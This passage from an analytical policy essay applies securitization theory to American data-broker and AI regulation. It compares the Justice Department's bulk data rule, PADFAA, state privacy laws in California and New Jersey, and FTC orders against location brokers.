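The Estonian case suggests that securitization comes in degrees and that different audiences can respond differently. The 1998 book barely addresses either point, and later scholars have revised the theory in several directions.

Didier Bigo, a political sociologist who studies police and border agencies, argues that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to dramatic speeches. In Bigo's view, security professionals create most insecurity through their daily work, by building databases, profiling travelers and competing for budgets. Wæver supplies some evidence for this, noting that after the Cold War, security institutes took an interest in migration, drugs and the environment partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts in work. If Bigo is right, an issue can become securitized without anyone breaking a rule or declaring an emergency. The audits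 and record-keeping duties in the Justice Department's data rule could be enough. Researchers would then learn more from staffing, budgets and forms than from presidential orders.

In Thierry Balzacq's revision, which focuses on context and audience, officials succeed when they choose words that match what their listeners already feel and need. This explains the American record on data better than the original theory does. Security arguments failed to save the consumer bureau's data broker proposal and the senators' 2022 bill, while PADFAA passed easily just after the TikTok vote. But an account that relies on context can explain almost any result after the fact. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, acknowledges that scholars have never agreed on how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, which makes it hard to choose between rival explanations of the same case.

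The review includes Paul Roe's useful distinction between moral and formal support. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, failed to persuade the public that Britain should invade Iraq in 2003, but Parliament's vote for the war was enough. Researchers studying the data measures should therefore ask whose agreement officials needed. Congress had to pass PADFAA, but Biden could issue his order without a vote.

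Olaf Corry proposes a logic of risk that is separate from the logic of threat. A threat comes from someone who might be stopped, while a risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which governments manage indefinitely without expecting to remove it. Under the logic of risk, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) summarize it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, officials no longer need to claim that survival is at stake. They weigh security alongside social and economic aims, and they plan for the long term instead of reacting to an emergency. The Justice Department's rule mixes the logics of threat and risk. Its thresholds and audits belong to risk management, but it applies them only to dealings with six named countries. Risk management also has a drawback, because a government that treats danger as permanent can leave people permanently anxious and encourage them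 to police themselves.

Rita Floyd disputes Wæver's general preference for desecuritization. Floyd thinks securitizing an issue can be morally right if it meets all three conditions set out in a 2011 article. There must be an objective threat to something's existence, whatever politicians say about it. The thing under threat must be morally worth protecting, which would exclude a regime that abuses its own people. The response must be appropriate to the threat. Floyd fills the gap in Wæver's account by expecting analysts to check whether the danger is real.

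The bulk data rule meets these conditions fairly well. American lives and institutions are worth protecting, and hostile governments can buy the data. It is harder to say whether the threat is existential. Tracking can get individual soldiers killed, but nobody has shown that data sales endanger the survival of the United States. The response may also be too small, because a foreign intelligence service can try to get the same records through an American company that hides whom it works for. Securitization theorists mostly worry about the opposite problem, governments going too far.

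Roe defends security politics on procedural grounds, arguing that legislators can hurry a bill through and still examine it, so speed alone does not put a law beyond democratic control. In the House debate on PADFAA, members of both parties said that the bill did not go far enough, which supports Roe to some extent. But their criticism did not change the bill that the House passed.

### Threat language and risk language in AI policy

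Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the logics of threat and risk in 25 American documents and statements about AI, which they selected from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and the *New York Times*. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They treated urgent language and threat terms as signs of threat logic, and references to the causes of harm or to conventional regulation as signs of risk logic.

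The codes separated quite clearly. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" did so once. The differences between documents were also large:

| Document | Share of codes on militarization | Share of codes on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 1.60% | 20.32% |
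| Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 10.67% | 3.34% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's structure and mission shape how it describes AI. They also considered whether the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based texts come from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies mostly used the language of risk.

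Scientists tended to name a different referent object. Many of their statements presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing theorists call macrosecuritization. One example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think rivalry between states could crowd out this wider concern, but they do not treat national security framing as always harmful. Rules from Washington that made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft would also keep those models from criminals. They add that governments can adopt many AI rules without any security argument. Drug makers and airlines already routinely report test results to regulators.

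The study is a better guide to how American institutions talk than to what they do. The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves and included none from foreign governments. The texts they discuss end in 2024, before Trump's second term and EO 14409. The researchers do not report whether a second person coding the same passages would have applied the same labels. The central finding is also partly circular, because a commission on national security will write about national security. Counting codes also cannot show whether any audience accepted the claims, and the Copenhagen School considers an issue securitized only if an audience does.

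However, *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), a larger comparison of official language, concludes that the United States, the European Union and China use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang analyzed policy texts from 2023 to 2025, recording which terms appeared within 15 words of each other and measuring which were best connected. In the American texts, "risk", "rights" and "privacy" were among the best-connected terms, "education", "employment" and "finance" were among the influential ones, and "safety" appeared near "robustness" and "reliability". The European texts centered on high-risk systems and the procedures for certifying them. In the Chinese texts, the nearest neighbor of *anquan* was "stability".

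The American result looks more like the consumer frame than the security frame, since schools, jobs, finance and privacy are standard subjects for consumer and civil rights agencies. But the result depends heavily on the choice of documents, which included Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded by Trump. The Chinese result cannot separate the two frames, because *anquan* means both safety and security. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) gives a more direct account of China. The central government uses security language to mobilize local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public, and in Zeng's view this could turn the country inward and damage its own AI industry.

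### Security as a reason not to regulate

Most of these critics worry that security language makes governments do too much, but it can also persuade them to do too little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win a race for AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that state rules might undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable models.

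Companies made this argument before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing about Facebook users' privacy included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that the company was ready to answer a consumer complaint with a security argument.

Abiri's explanation for why this works is close to Wæver's. People can reasonably disagree about how strictly to regulate a product, but if the question becomes national survival, leniency starts to look like the only patriotic answer. The Copenhagen School had in mind a state taking special powers over an industry, whereas here the industry gets a special exemption from the state.

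Abiri then asks whether deregulation would make a country safer. It would first have to produce a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that worried Dagher in 2026, suggests that such leads are still short. The case for deregulation also assumes that rules slow companies down, while Abiri argues that clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty. This part of Abiri's argument is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Finally, Abiri expects racing ahead to reduce security, first by making propaganda and cyberattacks easier, then by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging governments to deploy systems nobody can control.

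This is a security argument for more regulation. People can therefore use the security frame on either side, and the frame alone does not determine how strict the law will be. Abiri's evidence consists largely of speeches and company submissions, which show what companies and politicians wanted but not whether security language got it for them. Many of the same politicians oppose business regulation for ordinary economic reasons, and the most ambitious proposal failed.

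The pattern also appears in China. When the government issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a proposal to license every service in advance, and Abiri links this to the wish to keep up with the United States. The government kept security assessments and strict content controls, so it relaxed the rules for companies but not the limits on what citizens could read. Abiri admits that the evidence on motives is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes these decisions.

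In Europe the question has been whose priorities should shape existing and forthcoming laws. Mügge, in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), observes that governments increasingly provide security by regulating companies, and argues that security aims are also entering areas of regulation that used to be about commerce. European officials had to decide whether AI's military uses were important enough to determine how they regulated all AI, and whether to put the alliance with Washington before Europe's own approach. Mügge considered both questions open in 2023. The European case shows that framing AI as a security issue can change a consumer or market rule even while the same regulator stays in charge.

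### What the theory predicts

Wæver and Buzan did not write about data brokers or AI testing, so any prediction about who acts, what officials disclose and which remedy they choose is an inference from their work. The prediction must also be falsifiable, because a researcher who counts harsh new rules, missing rules and routine paperwork all as signs of securitization will find securitization everywhere. The fairest test compares how officials treated the same harm before and after they began to call it a security threat.

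| Question | Prediction once officials adopt the security frame | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Security agencies take the lead, and consumer agencies lose powers, staff or cases on the same problem. | Consumer agencies keep or gain work on the problem after security agencies join in. |
| What officials disclose | Officials publish less about their reasons, targets and results than consumer agencies did, and outsiders have fewer chances to object. | Security agencies publish as much as consumer agencies did, and change their plans after public criticism. |
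| Which remedy they choose | Officials act against a foreign enemy and let domestic companies go on doing the same thing to the same people. | Officials use security law to restrain domestic companies whoever the customer is, or to repair the harm for everyone affected. |

The prediction about remedies, which combines Wæver's point about looking for danger abroad with Abiri's about exemptions at home, is that rules on foreigners will tighten while rules on domestic companies stay the same or loosen. If Congress placed binding safety duties on American AI developers and justified them by national security, that would count against this prediction.

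Timing alone is not enough to confirm this theory, because consumer agencies can lose work for other reasons. The consumer bureau's decision to drop its data broker proposal would support the theory only if officials had treated the Justice Department's security rule as a reason to do without the consumer one. The bureau gave other grounds, and the administration might well have dropped the proposal even if the Justice Department had never written its rule.

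The evidence could also favor Bigo over Wæver. Under Wæver's version, we would expect broken rules, hurried decisions and secrecy. If the Justice Department keeps publishing its rules and answering questions while its security staff and the paperwork it requires from companies continue to grow, Bigo's version will describe the change better. Researchers would then learn little from public comment periods about whether data sales had become a security matter, and would need to look at budgets and job descriptions instead.

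## The third view: protect people from every buyer, and security follows

Bigo and Wæver study what happens to an issue once security officials take it over. Other critics accept what those officials say about foreign spies but think the officials have picked a weak remedy. These critics prefer an ordinary privacy law that covers every company and every buyer, because an adversary cannot buy or steal data that nobody collected. Such a law would protect soldiers along with everyone else.

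EPIC, the privacy group, is the best-known organization in this camp. In November 2026, more than a year after the Justice Department's rule took effect, Sara Geoghegan of EPIC still described the data broker industry as largely unregulated in a television interview that EPIC reposted. The idea predates the rule. Kans (2021), in *Data Brokers and National Security*, complained that people who work on privacy too often treat national security as a separate subject. Chin (2023), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covered foreign access to data brokers alongside the gaps in American privacy law.

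Senator Ron Wyden only partly holds this view. He has called for treating the whole adtech industry as a security threat, whoever its customers are. But he has also sponsored bills whose restrictions depend on where the buyer is, including one that would have stopped companies from exporting Americans' data to certain countries (Boyd, 2021, *Bill Would Prohibit Sale of Americans' Personal Data to Adversarial Countries*).

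### Ways around a rule about the buyer

In February 2024, on the day Biden ordered limits on bulk data sales, Swire and Sacks (2024) predicted in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security* that a determined adversary would get around the limits. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, served on President Obama's intelligence review group. Samm Sacks studies Chinese technology policy at New America and Yale.

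A foreign intelligence service could get around Biden's order by setting up a company in the United States. The emergency powers law behind the order applies only to foreign activities, so a purchase would go through if the buyer looked American. Swire and Sacks added that brokers had no way to find out whether an apparently American customer was doing business with China.

It could also buy through a third country. *Data Brokerage and the Third-Country National Security Problem* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a German firm that buys from an American broker on behalf of the Chinese government. The Datastream file shows how hard such chains of sales are to trace. Datastream told Wyden's office that the data was meant for digital advertising, which would normally involve passing it to many other companies. Its lawyer later told reporters that the data was never intended for resale. A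 broker will struggle to learn where its own files end up if a senator cannot get a consistent account of where one file came from.

The Justice Department's final rule does deal with resale. An American company selling bulk data to a foreign buyer must have the buyer promise in the contract not to pass it on to a country of concern. Sherman, who is also scholar in residence at EPIC, calls this a good requirement because it lets the government punish a seller who knows that the buyer will break the promise. It does much less against a front company, which will readily sign such a promise. The list of countries of concern also leaves out Belarus, which Sherman describes as a de facto Russian client state.

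Buyers can also get around the rule by making many small purchases that add up to a large one, because it applies only to bulk sales. Banks have the same problem with criminals who split up cash deposits, and Swire and Sacks point out that regulators have spent years writing rules against this practice.

Finally, hackers can steal data without posing as customers. Chicago Policy Review's *Data Brokers* holds brokers responsible for guarding data against hackers as well as hostile customers. The Chinese military stole data from Equifax this way in 2017. Sherman adds that foreign companies can collect Americans' data themselves, through apps and advertising networks.

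These are mostly arguments about what a foreign intelligence service could do. Neither article documents a government buying data through a front company, though the brokers who sold to the Duke researchers made it look easy. Sherman still sees some use in buyer-based rules, since export controls can be evaded in the same way and still hinder adversaries. But he wants Congress to limit the sale of many kinds of data about all Americans to any buyer, and to limit what companies collect.

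Swire and Sacks also worried that the order would harm the United States. It came soon after Washington had withdrawn its support for free data flows in trade talks, and they feared that other governments would copy it and make companies keep data within their borders. American technology firms would then lose business abroad. American intelligence agencies would lose access to data, because they can lawfully demand foreigners' data only from companies that hold or control it in the United States. Swire and Sacks made this forecast before the Justice Department had drafted its rule. They preferred a nationwide privacy law, such as the 2022 bill that failed.

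### Germany already had a general privacy law

The Datastream file complicates the case for this view. The phones were in Germany, where EU data protection law already applied to every buyer, foreign or not, but the data was still on sale.

A defender of general privacy law has two answers. The European law allows companies to share data if the user consents, and the consent in this case was doubtful. German regulators would also have had trouble enforcing their rules against a broker in Florida, while an American law could reach that broker easily. Both answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to general laws that stop the sales, and a law that relies on consent may not.

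### California: one request to every broker

California residents can now use a single form to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. The state's Delete Act, signed in October 2023, led to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, opened to the public on January 1, 2026. A request reaches more than 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The platform turns a person's details into codes by hashing, a one-way calculation, so brokers never receive the details. Brokers compare the codes with their records and delete what matches. People can improve the match by adding their phone's advertising ID, the same kind of identifier that let reporters follow phones across Germany.

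Since August 1, brokers have had to check the platform at least once every 45 days and delete matching data within 45 days. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 users on June 2. By November 24 the agency had counted over 600,000, with an average of more than 200 deletions each, according to Tobin (2026) in *The Fine Print*, a column on the app company Sirveil's blog. Under the older system, people had to write to each broker separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that about a quarter of the state's roughly 570 brokers said they had received no deletion requests under that system.

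Tobin notes that the agency did not explain in its November announcement how it counts a deletion, and that an earlier announcement referred to profiles "being reported deleted" by the brokers. A status of "deleted" also means only that the broker removed data the law does not exempt, so Tobin warns that a company may keep some of its file. Brokers must undergo an audit every three years from January 1, 2028, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform Update* (2026). In November 2026, the agency proposed requiring them to hire independent auditors, according to Appel's *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (2026).

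California's data broker registry collects information that a security agency might want. Brokers must disclose whether, in the past year, they sold data to or shared it with China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, the federal government, law enforcement, or developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that a wrong answer costs $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest, and that the agency has already found brokers giving incorrect information. In September 2026, a Virginia broker that had registered late agreed to pay $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

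DROP is weak as a security measure because its 600,000 users are only about 1.5 percent of California's population. A foreign intelligence service watching the naval bases in San Diego would still find nearly all the phones there, and its hourly counts of people in a building would hardly change. To protect a base, the law would have to cover people even if they never fill in a form.

### New Jersey: a ban that the state has hesitated to enforce

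On June 30, 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed A5328, which bans the sale of sensitive data to anyone. The ban applies even if the person the data describes has consented, according to ZwillGen's *New Jersey Enacts New Data Broker Registration Requirements and Sensitive Data Restrictions* (2026). Sensitive data includes precise location, health, religion, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and data from a known child, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). The ban covers businesses of any size, including companies that sell their own customers' data. PADFAA does not cover those companies, an omission Sherman had criticized.

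New Jersey can fine a broker, or a company that supplies brokers, $50,000 for each sensitive record it sells or offers for sale. The Duke researchers paid about 22 cents a person for a file on the health conditions of 15,000 military personnel. If those people were New Jersey residents, the maximum penalty for selling the file today would be $750 million.

The law also sets up a public registry. Brandmeyer's *Data Brokers & Beyond*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that annual fees run from $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on how many residents' data a company sells, and that failing to register costs $2,500 a day with no upper limit. Companies don't have to register yet, and the state expects the first registration period to run from April 1 to June 30, 2027, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026).

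The ban itself took effect at once, but nobody can be sure the state will enforce it. Legislators had introduced the bill only two days before it became law. On July 10 an unnamed senior official said the state would not enforce the law until the legislature fixed its defects (Wildstein, 2026, *Sherrill administration will suspend enforcement of new data law*). Two days later the attorney general's office said only that it would decide case by case (Wildstein, 2026, *Confusion persists over enforcement of N.J. data privacy law*). Brian Bergen, a Republican assemblyman, then argued that the executive branch had no power to suspend a statute. At the end of September the legislature had still not amended the law.

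Even full enforcement would leave a security gap. New Jersey's list of sensitive data omits military status, which PADFAA's includes, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under New Jersey law, a broker could probably still sell any American customer the basic lists of active-duty personnel that the Duke researchers bought. Swire and Sacks had criticized Biden's order for relying on a short list of sensitive categories, and the same criticism applies to the state bans. They cited the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who calls that approach "a dead end" because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts.

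New Jersey's exemptions include data that credit reporting agencies such as Equifax handle under federal credit law. General privacy laws tend to make exceptions for banks, hospitals and credit bureaus because they need personal data to operate, but those institutions are also attractive targets for hackers.

### Lawful users and uneven state laws

Political campaigns were among the first to complain about New Jersey's law, because the voter files they buy often include estimates of race and religion. Greenwood (2026), in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*, reports that Data Trust, the main Republican supplier, said compliance would cost millions of dollars and might force it to drop the state. The president of its competitor L2 said his firm could afford the fee but objected on principle. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, argues more generally that rules on brokers should target documented harms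 and leave legitimate business alone.

Much of this complaint is about hasty drafting. New Jersey's definition of a sale lacks the usual exceptions for transfers to a company's own affiliates or to a business supplying something the customer ordered, but a more careful law could include them. Delaware's law, signed in September 2026, allows the sale of sensitive data when it is "strictly necessary" for a product the consumer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). Exempting campaigns would be riskier because a foreign agent could pose as a campaign consultant as easily as the Duke team presented itself as market researchers. Each type of buyer that lawmakers exempt gives a front company another identity to use.

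State laws also protect people unequally. Maryland and New Jersey ban the sale of all sensitive data, while Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of some kinds, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026). Most states have no such ban. The differences may matter especially for the armed forces, because service members often keep their legal residence in one state while living on a base in another. *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, published by the California Law Review, discusses a central deletion system as a way to "close the unevenness among state laws". Companies may not respond to a strict state law by applying its rules everywhere. Data Trust, for example, talked about leaving New Jersey instead.

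### Is selling data a form of speech?

Data brokers argue that limits on selling information violate the First Amendment. They have a useful precedent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug marketers from using records of which medicines doctors prescribed. ZwillGen expects that New Jersey's ban could also face a constitutional challenge.

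After a gunman killed a federal judge's son at the family's New Jersey home in 2020, the state let judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses. The gunman was an American lawyer, so a rule about foreign buyers would not have stopped him. Data brokers say the New Jersey law is unconstitutional. In August 2026 a federal appeals court was considering that question while dozens of lawsuits against brokers continued, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*.

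*Sorrell* may help the case for broad laws. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out certain speakers and uses while leaving the records available to almost everyone else. It suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would be a different case. On that reasoning, a ban that covers every buyer may be safer than one aimed at a few disfavored buyers. However, courts tend to defer to Congress on foreign threats, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the TikTok law, so a measure like PADFAA is probably less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than New Jersey's ban.

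### Can such a law pass without a security argument?

The failed federal privacy bills suggest that Congress won't pass a general law on its merits, so defenders of the security frame conclude that a narrow rule is the best available. But Maryland, New Jersey and Delaware all restricted sales of sensitive data without waiting for Congress, and Delaware did so over the advertising industry's opposition. New Jersey's experience, however, suggests that a legislature can pass such a law quickly partly because few people have read it, and then come under pressure to retreat.

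Some people in this camp don't want to wait for a complete law. In *Biden's Sensitive Data EO Takes an Important Step*, Sherman (2024) said the executive branch was right to act on the easiest security risks without waiting for Congress. Even Swire and Sacks saw a possible benefit in Biden's order. Since the ChoicePoint scandal of 2004, credit reporting agencies have had to check that the people buying credit histories are legitimate. If the order pushed data brokers to adopt similar checks, a later privacy law could build on them.

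### Common ground with the other two views

Defenders of general privacy law agree with the security officials about the danger. EPIC, for example, would not dispute the warning about brokered location data in a Lawfare article defending the Justice Department's rule. The two sides disagree about whether the main problem is the American sellers or the foreign buyers.

Supporters of this view, like the securitization theorists, distrust policies that look for danger only abroad. Swire and Sacks advised the Biden administration to talk less about China and more about changing the data broker industry, which is close to what Wæver means by desecuritization. Wæver would probably still be uneasy with the slogan that privacy is good for security. If lawmakers protect privacy because spies exploit its absence, they have less reason to protect a stalking victim whose address no foreign government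 wants. Protecting people from every buyer would also mean restricting sales to American police and intelligence agencies, and few defenders of the security frame have asked for that.

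## Do the US data rules stop the harm?

Two federal measures, the Justice Department's bulk data rule and PADFAA, restrict the sale of Americans' data to foreign buyers, but neither restricts sales to American agencies or advertisers. Under both, whether a sale is legal depends largely on who the buyer is. Many ordinary sales are still legal under one measure and illegal under the other, because the two define foreign buyers, sellers and sensitive data differently.

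### How the bulk data rule works

The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), names six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons" linked to those countries. A foreign company is a covered person if it is registered or has its main place of business in one of the six countries, or if those countries or other covered persons together own at least half of it. A foreigner is a covered person if they live in one of the countries, or work for one of the governments or for a covered company. The attorney general can add anyone else who acts for one of the six governments.

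Residence matters more than citizenship. A Russian citizen living in France is generally not a covered person. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person, so a Chinese citizen in Chicago may buy data that a Chinese citizen in Shanghai may not. A company registered only in the United States is also a US person, even if a Chinese company owns all of it.

For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold:

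| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as data on a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

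The seller must add up all the data it has given the same buyer over the past 12 months. If a file mixes several types of data, the lowest threshold applies. A list that links names only to addresses, phone numbers and other contact details doesn't count. Removing names or encrypting a file does not take it outside the rule. Many state privacy laws are looser on this point, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), a guide by lawyers at White & Case.

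The rule covers two kinds of government-related data in any amount. The first is any precise location inside more than 120 mapped areas, several of them around San Diego. The second is sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government employees or contractors, including the military. The rule's examples include a file advertised as "military personnel who like to read" and a list of home addresses described as those of active-duty officers in a Maryland county. A broker therefore could not sell a Chinese company even a few names from the files that the Duke University researchers bought. But if the seller does not mention the military, the rule applies only when the sale crosses the ordinary thresholds.

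The rule separates prohibited deals from restricted ones. It prohibits data brokerage, meaning a sale, license or similar commercial transfer to a recipient that did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. This covers more than the companies usually called data brokers. An American app breaks the rule if it knowingly carries a tracking tool that sends bulk data to a Chinese-owned social media company for advertising. So does a company that licenses a chatbot to its Chinese parent if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the bulk health data it was trained on. The rule also prohibits almost any deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genetic or related biological data.

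In a restricted deal, a covered person gets access to other kinds of data as a supplier, employee or investor. For example, an American games company might hire a programmer in China who can see players' face data. The company may do this if it follows security requirements, set by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), that are meant to keep the covered person from getting at the data. It must also write a compliance program that a responsible employee certifies every year, pay for a yearly independent audit, and keep records for ten years.

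Sales to other foreign buyers are legal if the buyer promises by contract not to resell the data to a covered person or a country of concern. The American seller must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days, but the rules do not require the seller to check what the buyer does afterward. In the Duke purchases, the researchers' second round of orders appeared to come from Singapore, which is not one of the six countries of concern, so a broker could still fill those orders if the customer signed the promise. A broker that turns down an illegal offer must also report it to the Justice Department within 14 days, including the would-be buyer's name if known.

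The exemptions cover a lot of routine business. Banks and payment companies can send data abroad as part of their services, and an online marketplace can give a merchant in China a shopper's address and card details. Companies can share payroll records with their foreign subsidiaries. Other exemptions cover phone roaming, travel, published material, drug approvals and many clinical trials. The government also exempted its own official business and the work of its contractors and grantees. A hospital with a federal grant for genetic research could therefore give bulk genetic data to a covered laboratory in China, although the rule treats that data as the most sensitive.

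The Justice Department can also allow deals that the rule would otherwise forbid, through a general license for a class of transactions or a specific license for a single one. The department aims to decide on a specific license within 45 days, and it needs the agreement of the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. A company that is unsure about a deal it is actually planning can ask for an advisory opinion.

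Sellers are liable if they act "knowingly", which includes cases where they should have known. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Anderson and colleagues give the fixed amount as $377,700 after adjusting for inflation. For a $600 file like one the Duke team bought, the maximum would be the fixed amount. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The rule also bans deals designed to avoid it, such as flying a buyer from China to the United States to collect the data there.

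### PADFAA: fewer countries and no minimum

PADFAA, in the version the House passed as H.R. 7520, bars data brokers from selling or otherwise making available sensitive data about people in the United States to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or any entity they control. A data broker is any company that is paid to pass on data it did not collect directly, except for service providers that handle data for a client, news publishers, companies that publish information already open to the public, and companies whose product is something other than sensitive data. Swire (2024), a white paper published two weeks after the law passed, found that some of the law's definitions were ambiguous.

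The law's test for foreign control is stricter than the bulk data rule's. A buyer counts as foreign-controlled if companies or people from the four countries own at least 20 percent of it, compared with 50 percent under the rule. The test also covers anyone subject to the direction or control of such companies or people, and it applies to American-registered companies as well as foreign ones.

Sensitive data includes health, income, race, religion, membership in the armed forces, private messages, web browsing over time, location to within 1,850 feet, and anything about a person under 17. There is no volume threshold, so one person's record is enough. There are no licenses, audits or contract clauses for sales to other foreigners.

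The FTC enforces PADFAA, and companies can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Unlike the bulk data rule, PADFAA's ban also covers sellers who act unknowingly. But under the FTC Act, the agency can collect these penalties only from a company that knew, or clearly should have known, that the law prohibited its conduct.

Another gap in PADFAA is that it protects only a "natural person residing in the United States", which may not include a soldier stationed at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. The bulk data rule covers American citizens wherever they are.

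### One broker, five sales

To see how the two measures work together, suppose an American broker has bought precise location records for 50,000 phones from several app makers. The phones' owners live in the United States, none of the recorded locations is inside a listed government area, and the broker does not market the file as data about government staff. It offers the file to a Chinese firm, a French firm with only French owners, an American advertiser and a US government agency. Separately, it offers the Chinese firm records for 900 phones, and has sold it nothing else that year.

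| Offer | Bulk data rule | PADFAA |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 phones to the Chinese firm | Banned, since the threshold is 1,000 | Banned |
| 50,000 phones to the French firm | Allowed if the contract forbids selling the data on to covered persons or the six countries | Allowed without conditions |
| 50,000 phones to the American advertiser | Allowed | Allowed |
| 50,000 phones to the US agency | Allowed | Allowed |
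| 900 phones to the Chinese firm | Allowed, because it is below the threshold | Banned |

The bulk data rule adds up a year's sales to the same buyer, which weakens the criticism that a foreign intelligence service could build a large file from many small purchases. After buying records of 900 phones, the Chinese firm would go over the limit if it bought records of another 101. But ten unconnected Chinese firms could each buy records of 900 phones, unless the Justice Department showed that they meant to evade the rule. PADFAA bans all these sales, but it does not apply to buyers in Cuba or Venezuela.

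PADFAA would also not apply to a weather app selling its own users' locations, because the app would have collected the data directly. The bulk data rule does cover the app, but only above 1,000 phones, so the app could legally sell the Chinese firm the records of 900. That many phones would be useful to a spy. German reporters found up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, so a file covering everyone who visited a base of that size could fall well below the threshold. The list of mapped areas protects the American bases it includes, because even one location point inside them makes a sale illegal. But it won't protect a soldier whose phone appears at home or in a bar outside the fence.

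The results also depend on who owns the buyer. If a Chinese company owned 30 percent of the French firm, PADFAA would ban the sale, and the bulk data rule would still require only the contract clause. If the advertiser were the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, PADFAA would ban that sale too. The bulk data rule would allow it as a sale between two US persons, but the subsidiary would break the rule if it then sold the file to its parent. A foreign intelligence service buying through an American company must therefore register the company in the United States and hide who owns it.

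The two sales inside the United States are legal in every version of the example. The advertiser could use the file to work out who visits an abortion clinic, and neither measure would apply unless the data went abroad.

### FTC orders that cover every buyer

The FTC's orders against location brokers, by contrast, restrict the seller whoever the customer is. If the broker in the example were under the order that Kochava accepted in May 2026, it could not sell sensitive location data to the Chinese firm, the French firm, the advertiser or anyone else without the phone owner's express consent. The order proposed for Gravy Analytics in December 2024 was similar, but it allowed some sales for national security and law enforcement, so the government agency might still get its file.

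The FTC's January 2024 order against X-Mode Social, a location broker in Virginia, and its successor Outlogic shows how detailed such orders can be. The company had to stop selling sensitive location data and check that the apps supplying its data had obtained informed consent. It had to delete the location data it had already collected, and any products made from it, unless it got people's consent or made the data anonymous or no longer sensitive. It also had to let people withdraw consent and have their location data deleted. On request, it had to tell people who had bought their data or give them a way to have it removed from the buyers' databases.

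Neither the bulk data rule nor PADFAA gives individuals rights like these. The orders have serious limits too. Each binds one company and usually its successors, generally for 20 years, while competitors can continue the same practices. The ban on sales covers only location data tied to sensitive places, such as clinics, shelters and churches. The rights help only people who know that a company they have never dealt with holds their data.

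X-Mode paid nothing under the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power it had most often used to win refunds. Some companies still pay in settlements. In 2024 the software maker Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million over sales of its customers' browsing records, and the FTC set the money aside for customers.

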